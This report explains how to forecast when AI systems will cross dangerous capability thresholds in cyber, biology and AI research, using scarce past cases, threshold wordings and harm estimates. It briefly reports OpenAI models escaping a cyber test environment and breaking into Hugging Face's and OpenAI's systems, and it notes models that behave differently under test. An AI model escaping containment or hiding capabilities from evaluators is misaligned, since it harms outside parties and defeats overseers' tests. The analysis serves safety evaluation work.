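# Forecasting when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities, from few past cases

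## What an early-warning forecast has to do

Early-warning forecasting of dangerous AI capabilities means trying to estimate when an AI system will first be able to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers and governments want the estimate because safeguards take time to build. Developers have to set up monitoring, restrict access and protect the model against theft. Software makers have to patch flaws, and DNA suppliers have to screen orders.

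The idea of using tests of AI models as an early warning goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They pointed out that a developer about to train a large new model already has weaker ones to study, from earlier training runs and from experiments leading up to the new model. The developer should test those for early forms of the dangerous ability and try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. It should then keep testing at regular intervals while the new model trains. If the results are worrying, it can delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that tests of small models may miss abilities that emerge only at larger scale, which is still a problem.

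### Four terms

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could enable large-scale harm, through misuse or the system's own actions. There is no agreed threshold for large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators in California and New York set a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

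Whether an AI skill is dangerous depends on what else its user would still need to cause harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The money, expertise, equipment or access they already have provides some of the rungs, and AI adds more. In cyber, where the whole operation happens on computers, a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws may supply most of the rungs. In biology, good laboratory guidance is one rung, and a novice would still lack materials and hands-on skill. The ability to do AI research harms nobody directly, but it counts as a dangerous capability because it could bring the others sooner.

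An *evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. For cyber, testers can set an AI agent loose on a simulated corporate network and count how many steps of an attack it completes; one such simulation has 32 steps. For biology, they can compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. CSIS cites a study of this kind in which non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work. These results are compatible because writing a protocol is different from carrying one out, but a forecaster who treated either as the overall result for biology would be badly mistaken. For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual rate of AI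 progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend.

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology, cyber and AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, and in cyber if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches High in AI research if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release, except in AI research, where it requires only tighter security. At Critical, it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Other companies set different thresholds.

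*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. A cyber tester might give the model a command line and let it run for hours. In biology, specialists might rework the questions until the answers stop improving, and a tester of AI research ability might give the model enough computing power to run its own experiments. A low score after weak elicitation reflects the tester's limited effort more than the model's ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

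### Three dates on one line

A forecaster aims to give a warning before three events, which happen in order. The first is the *onset*, the date on which some AI system first has the capability, whether or not anyone knows it. The second is the first adequate test, meaning the first evaluation with suitable tasks and strong enough elicitation to reveal what the system can do. The third is the *recognition date*, when a developer, tester or government first says that the threshold has been or may have been crossed. *Lead time* is the time from the warning to the onset, and *detection lag* is the time from the onset to recognition.

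In a hypothetical case, a forecaster issues a warning in January, a model acquires the capability in July, testers first examine it properly in September, and the developer announces the result in October. The lead time, from warning to acquisition, is six months, and the detection lag, from acquisition to announcement, is three. The public knows only the dates of the warning and the announcement, so it credits the forecaster with nine months' notice. If safeguards take eight months to build, the warning seems early enough but actually came two months too late.

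Real systems have shown the same gap. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, could significantly increase performance. Shevlane and colleagues use the case to illustrate what they call capability overhang, an ability that a model has but researchers have not noticed.

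Testing has improved since, but not enough to close the gap, and its weaknesses lengthen the detection lag. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. OpenAI is a little more hopeful. It says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though passing them doesn't show that the model has crossed it. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

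To get a warning in time, developers test for capabilities below the dangerous level. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes "early warning evaluations" with "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level acts as a safety buffer. How long the buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress, so the developer reserves the right to test more often or to move the threshold. The developer also admits in the framework that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than it put into assessing the risk.

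Recognition can also come too early. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule that out. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Such a *precautionary designation* creates a recognition date for an onset that may not have occurred.

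Recognition also does not always happen on a single day. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra "may meet" the Critical cyber threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed the model did. The recognition date should be the date of the first public report that a model may meet the threshold, in this case 18 August. Anyone who waits for confirmation will record this crossing at least two weeks later.

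### Why there are so few cases

A forecaster of dangerous capabilities has only a handful of past cases in which an AI system crossed a capability threshold, compared with the millions of accidents an insurer can use to price car insurance. There are several reasons for this shortage, and they compound.

Few organisations build leading AI systems. Training one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even a rich company can afford only a few such models a year. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared.

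The record is also short. Developers began writing thresholds down in 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, already listed forecasting among its aims. The thresholds have changed in the roughly three years since, so one that a model crosses under one edition of a framework may not exist in the next. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category only in April 2025. Anthropic deferred a decision on a cyber threshold and then dropped the category in February 2026, as Anterola and colleagues recount. OpenAI was revising its framework again by August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

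Each threshold has only one onset. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two levels in each of three areas, so it can yield at most six onsets, however many models the company trains. Similar thresholds at rival companies don't add to that number, because the first system anywhere to have the capability sets the date.

Counting models instead of crossings overstates the number of independent cases. In October 2026 OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which by the company's account also meets the Critical cyber threshold and keeps the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Counting both models gives two positive cases within two months, but the same company made them, with much the same knowledge and presumably many of the same methods, and judged them against the same threshold. Once Astra had crossed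 it, a crossing by Terra was close to expected. Terra is evidence of how quickly the capability gets cheaper, which is a different question. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed systems come to process information in similar ways, so even models from separate companies are not fully independent.

Finally, most people who want a forecast see only part of the record. Developers keep much of their internal testing private, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders can usually date a capability's announcement, but the forecast is about its onset, which may have occurred inside a company months earlier.

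### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* occurs when a dangerous capability appears with no warning, or with a warning too late to act on. A *false alarm* is a warning after which the capability does not appear within the period the forecaster named. The forecaster has to name a period because a warning that the capability will appear "soon" can never turn out false.

The two errors harm different people. A miss mostly harms outsiders, such as the hospital whose network goes down or the city with an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because companies have too little reason to spend money on preventing harm to third parties. A false alarm harms the developer first. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and safeguards are expensive to run. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about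 20% of computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also described its pause in training as a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI took these steps in response to dangers it considered real, but they would have set the company back just as much if the alarm had been false.

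The organisation best placed to raise the alarm therefore bears the burden of false alarms, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on others, which gives it a reason to wait. It is hard to know how strong that incentive is. Precautionary designations are evidence against a strong one, since a developer that makes one accepts the expense without proof that its model is dangerous. A miss can also hurt the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a timeline that CSIS describes, they also compromised OpenAI's own systems.

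Some false alarms also harm the public. Restricting a capable cyber model keeps it from the people defending networks, and a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence the "evidence dilemma". A forecast cannot remove this dilemma, but a good one changes how likely each choice is to be a mistake.

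### The parts of a forecast

A complete early-warning forecast has nine parts:

1. The threshold: a description of the capability exact enough for two people with the same evidence to agree on whether a model has it.
2. The record of cases: the past crossings that count, each with a date or a range of possible dates.
3. The rate: an estimate of how often crossings occur, with an error range that reflects how few there have been.
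4. Early signs: results from easier tests and smaller models, and rare outputs in which a capability first shows itself.
5. The trend: a measured line of progress, extended to the level at which the threshold sits.
6. The change of pace: a check on whether progress is accelerating, particularly as AI systems take over parts of AI research.
7. Judgement: the probabilities that experts give where measurements run out.
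8. The alarm: a rule for when a probability is high enough to act on, given what a miss and a false alarm would each cost.
9. Validation: a trial of the whole method on past data alone, followed by a comparison of its forecasts with what actually happened.

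## Defining the threshold

Many published thresholds are too loosely worded for two people to agree on whether a model has crossed them. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 against its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave "significant help" if the term was read literally. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and it expected to revise the text. A forecast that a model would first cross this threshold in 2027 was therefore already wrong under the literal reading, but could still prove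 correct under the intended one.

Dates for dangerous cyber capabilities vary just as much with the threshold. AI models first completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in April 2026. In August, OpenAI first reported that a model might meet its Critical cyber threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so there is no such date under its policy.

### Ability, added harm and expected harm

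OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, so a tester needs only the model, some tools and a set of targets to apply one.

Google and Google DeepMind base the threshold on the harm a model adds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A tester therefore has to estimate how attackers would fare with and without the model. That estimate depends on both the attackers and the defenders. If software makers patch faster, the added harm falls although the model is unchanged. The comparison also gets harder each year, since fewer attackers work without AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model can meet OpenAI's High threshold while remaining below Google's.

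Companies don't always keep to one approach. OpenAI's High threshold for biology includes a comparison with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year at least keeps the baseline from changing.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended expected harm as a more general measure for misuse thresholds. Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Anterola and colleagues build on this work by using the calculation to help decide where to set a capability threshold. They leave the decision to release a particular model to a fuller risk assessment.

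### The cyber wording in late 2026

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What a tester has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | The model's own performance |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | The model's own performance, on much harder targets |
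| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Attackers' results with the model and without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Nothing |

A single word in these definitions can move a date by months. OpenAI's High threshold covers the discovery "and" exploitation of flaws, so the slower of the two skills determines the date. The two skills advance at different speeds. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

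In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 wording called the High threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", because AI could massively boost human attackers before it automates anything, and that would already be frightening. The critic also thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely demanding.

OpenAI's summary of the Critical threshold is a little looser than the definition. *Path to Astra*, which announced that OpenAI's model had met the threshold, describes a system that could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels" in critical systems, "without human intervention". A model that needs occasional human help would fit the summary but arguably fail the definition. The difference may only reflect plain writing for a general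 audience, but a forecaster has to know which text will be used to decide whether a model has met the threshold.

OpenAI was also already rewriting its framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, the company judged under the old version that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, the first such crossing on record. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement since. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, but these govern how a model advances and do not set the thresholds. Google's latest version appears to be 3.1, from April 2026, which kept the cyber wording from September 2025. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the policies in July.

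### Putting numbers on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate these different wordings into one unit, dollars of expected harm a year. They divide cybercrime into pathways, such as phishing or attacks on critical infrastructure. For each pathway they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They calculate the expected annual harm with and without AI for each pathway, then add up the differences. They also multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for unrestricted public access through the developer's servers and 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can then remove its safeguards.

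Ransomware attacks on large companies provide an example, with figures that are illustrative, not measured. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success does $4 million of damage, for a total of $100 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000. These succeed 60% of the time, which gives 3,000 successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm. Limiting access to vetted customers multiplies the added harm on this pathway by 0.009, which cuts it to about $108 million.

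The estimate of added harm depends heavily on choices that look minor. The calculation applies the 60% success rate only to the extra attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. The 60% comes from the simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues also estimate a success rate of 8.4% by multiplying the probabilities of the separate phases of an attack, from getting in to collecting the money. At that rate, the added harm is only about $1.7 billion. The researchers acknowledge the sevenfold gap between the two rates but do not resolve it. The lower rate is also well below the 50% they assign to criminals working without AI, so the inputs are hard to reconcile.

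Across all ten pathways, a publicly available model at this level adds $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime damage. This figure scales with the estimate of total global cybercrime damage, which is $500 billion with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation leaves out AI that helps defenders. Public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year across that whole range. Anterola and colleagues borrow the $1 billion benchmark from California law, where it refers to a single incident. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring the added damage below $1 billion a year.

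About 73% of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime that needs little skill. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add almost $50 billion. AI models could therefore have crossed a threshold of $1 billion a year well before April 2026, and long before any model could break into a defended network by itself.

An expected-harm threshold also gives no single date when a capability becomes dangerous. A model that is above the threshold when anyone can use it may be below it when only vetted customers can. Forecasters would therefore have to predict the developer's release decisions as well as the model's abilities. This makes the threshold better suited to comparing ways of releasing a model than to predicting when a capability will arrive.

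### A floor for cyber and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, based on test performance rather than dollars, at which every company would have to strengthen its safeguards. A model crosses it when it completes the 32-step attack at least some of the time. Testers would fix the number of runs, the supporting software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in advance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in early 2026 and never finished. GPT-5.5 finished two out of ten runs in April and Mythos Preview finished six, although both averaged 22 steps. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to trigger. The proposed minimum would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

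One lucky run can still trigger this floor, despite the statistical rule meant to prevent that. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the specified exact method, Clopper–Pearson, this is true whenever there is at least one success. A stricter rule would require the lower end to exceed some positive rate, say 5%, and GPT-5.5's two successes out of ten would then fall short.

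The token budget matters as much as the statistics. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes a task with 100 million tokens might finish it with a billion. An attacker who can pay for a larger budget could therefore reach the capability before the official test detects it. Fixing the budget makes the test repeatable, but the recorded date then applies only to that budget.

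In biology, the same researchers could describe a floor but could not set one. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker must complete all six, so the probabilities multiply. If planning already succeeds half the time, an AI adviser that is perfect at planning can only double the overall chance. AI helps most with information, while several of the other stages depend on materials and hands-on skill.

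Some stages offer several routes, and an attacker needs only one to work, so a low chance of success on each route is less reassuring than it sounds. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Anterola and colleagues also cite laboratory automation and biological design tools as signs that the physical barriers are weakening.

Forecasters lack a test that covers every step toward a biological weapon, leaves room for higher scores, and has been confirmed by outsiders. Models score about 52% on a virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, but the test covers only some of the steps. Anthropic's trials with experts come closer to the full task, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under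 the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without error ranges, so both the rise and the later dip may be due to chance.

There have been almost no successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so forecasters can't check their probabilities against past cases as they can for cybercrime, where breach reports and insurance claims help correct bad estimates. The proposed floor therefore relies on experts to estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and it would require the gains to come at the stages that currently hold attackers back. Nobody has yet produced those estimates in a form that several companies accept.

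### Thresholds that moved or vanished

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability. The April 2025 version tracks three categories, and persuasion is not one of them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI does have a risk tier for harmful manipulation in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

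Anthropic's policy never set a threshold for its cyber category. Version 2.2 described the category as an ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and stated that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Version 3.0 removed the category in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack.

Suppose a forecaster had said in January 2026 that Anthropic would probably declare a cyber threshold crossed by the end of the year. The forecast would have failed, even though an Anthropic model gained much of the relevant ability. A second forecaster whose prediction depended on a fixed network-attack test would have been right in April. The difference between their scores would reflect corporate policy more than forecasting skill.

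Adding a new level can also make older forecasts ambiguous. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, covering harm that is significant but not severe. An older forecast that Google would find a model past "its biological threshold" could now refer to the new level or the higher one.

Revisions may also bias the record. If companies tend to redefine a threshold when their models get close to it, the record will omit crossings where they were most likely, and the past will look safer than it was. There is no evidence that Anthropic removed its category for that reason, and a company that learns more about a risk should improve its definitions. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that missing change logs made it hard to tell honest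 adaptation from retreat. Google does publish a change log, which helps.

Forecasters should copy the threshold's full wording and version number into the forecast and name who will judge it. They should also say in advance whether the forecast becomes void or is still judged under the old text if the company withdraws the threshold, since either rule is better than deciding after the result is known.

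### Precise or broad?

The advantage of a precise threshold is that anyone with the same simulated network, budget and number of runs can check whether a model finishes the task. They can also test old models to see how well a forecasting method would have done. A precise threshold also gives a company less room to reinterpret an inconvenient result. Vague wording is common, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because they relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

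A precise test can miss the danger. A model could lead to billions of dollars in additional fraud without completing the network attack that the test requires. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Leading models now score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one.

OpenAI has since proposed an even more precise kind of threshold. *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a single number that measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Because perplexity is such a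 general measure, a threshold based on it might settle a dispute about general progress, but it would be little help in judging whether a novice could make a weapon.

A broad threshold is tied to the harm people care about and still applies when attackers change their methods or a benchmark becomes too easy. It also lets a company reject a literal reading that makes no sense, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. But the company then decides what the words mean after seeing the result. Anthropic found even its lower chemical and biological threshold too loosely specified to judge with confidence, so an outsider forecasting when a model will cross it would have to predict Anthropic's judgement.

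*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines a *tripwire* as an ability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong, possibly expensive safeguards. To qualify, an ability must have a plausible route to harm, need safeguards that are hard enough to require planning, and be one that might arrive fairly soon. It must also carry a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The six candidates cover weapons advice for non-experts and for state programmes, cheaper mass persuasion, two cyber abilities, and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky calls them a sketch and allows that further analysis may weaken the case for any of them or point to better ones.

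He also requires that each tripwire be clear enough to guide a *limit evaluation*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For biological weapons, the test might be whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers would also build cheaper ones. Failing a good cheap test is strong evidence that the model would fail the limit evaluation too. Passing it proves much less, but is a reason to run a harder test.

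By this standard, the 32-step attack is a useful intermediate test. It covers a long chain of actions, but testers set the entry point into the network beforehand, and success does not show how often real attacks would succeed. Testing in biology is further behind because it has a growing number of cheap tests but no agreed limit evaluation to calibrate them against.

A forecaster can use the same pairing by giving separate probabilities for the test and for the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that some model passes a stated test within a year, and a 30% chance that a model that passes has the dangerous capability. If no model passes, there is a 5% chance that one has the capability anyway. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%. By the end of the year, it will be clear whether a model has passed, but the 30% estimate will remain open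 to argument and can change as better evidence comes in. Reporting both the 60% and the 20% gives readers a prediction they can check and an estimate of the danger itself.

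## Which past cases count, and when they happened

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had declared five crossings of a capability threshold. In three of them, the company said only that it could not rule out that its model had the capability. The table lists the first model that each company placed past each threshold.

| Threshold | First model | Recognition date | Evidence | Precautionary? |
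|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold for ASL-3 safeguards (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below the threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI, High in biology | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices | Yes |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI "treated" the model as High | Yes |
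| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Astra | 7 August 2026, confirmed on 1 September | Working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, through unknown flaws | At first |
| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Five tests of AI research and engineering | No |

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third of its numbered levels of safeguards, for any model that had reached certain thresholds or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below them. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 for the second reason. Two months later, OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a "precautionary approach". These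 quotations are from OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

OpenAI's first High rating in cyber is easy to misdate. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it on 5 February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that specialises in programming, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a different model as the first general-purpose one with safeguards for High cyber capability. A forecaster who had only the system card would date the first High rating 28 days late.

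Astra's recognition date is 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model was at Critical. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. A later OpenAI post, on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the model might be at Critical.

By 1 September, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating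 system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

The latest crossing appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The tests behind it are less direct evidence of danger than Astra's attacks were. Mowshowitz lists five in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of his detailed reviews of developers' safety documents. The model had to find out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and enter machine-learning competitions. Mowshowitz doubts the tests alone give a good picture, but thinks they suffice when combined with the experience of staff who use the model.

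The table leaves out several other announcements. CB-1, the lower chemical and biological threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy, covers largely the same danger as the 2025 threshold, so including both would count one crossing twice. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyber, but the company deliberately sets its alerts below the level that matters. Both GPT-6.2 models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber, but Astra had already crossed it. The table's five rows cover about four distinct capabilities, because Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent raised nearly the same worry about novices and biological weapons.

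### "Cannot rule out" is not "has"

A precautionary designation reflects the tester's uncertainty as well as the model's ability. Two equally capable models can receive different labels if the developer has a good test for one and a poor test for the other. The date of a designation can also depend on when safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting ASL-3 in place before its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, needed it, because it expected that upcoming models might. A developer that has already built the safeguards loses less by applying them when it is unsure whether a model needs them.

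The record should therefore include two dates, one for the first statement that a model may have the capability and one for the first that a model does have it. For the Critical level in cyber, these dates are 25 days apart. For the High level, the first date is 5 February 2026 and the second is 1 September at the latest, because a model at Critical is also past High.

In biology the gap is much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from 9 July, still described OpenAI as "treating" the models as High. The November card, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, states that OpenAI had "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold. That is 16 months after the designation of ChatGPT agent. The change may be mostly in the wording. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step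 up in biological capability. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the capability, some of its predecessors probably had it too.

Even a firm declaration can be disputed. On a test with recent V8 and Chrome flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target program in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the original Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and none solved the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so a strict reader could object to the label. The attacks on a real browser and operating system make that objection hard to defend for browsers, but it is easier to defend for "many" critical systems.

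### What later tests reveal about earlier models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The goal was to obtain the encrypted form of an administrator's password. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. An average run took 15 hours and cost about $168.

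The original Astra also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while OpenAI's earlier models never did. So the ability to beat this network arrived no later than the original Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The result became public about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so a forecaster who dated the ability from the news would be more than two months late. The same delay occurs when testers return to an old model with better tools or a larger computing budget and find that it could do the task all along. The forecaster should then move the latest possible onset back to the older model's date and keep the recognition date unchanged.

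AISI believes its test understates what the models can do. But the test may also overstate it, because the network was smaller than a real company's, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model's cyber safeguards were switched off.

A test can also miss a capability that a model has. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and the test detects it 70% of the time when it is there. If the model fails the test, the chance is still 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%. With a test that detects the capability 95% of the time, a failure cuts the chance to about 5%. Only the second result should count as convincing evidence that the capability is absent. Models may also behave differently under test than in real use, which lowers the detection rate by an amount testers rarely know.

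The detection rate is especially hard to estimate in biology. In November 2026, Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks, then judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what higher number would have changed its mind. Without a pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to CB-2.

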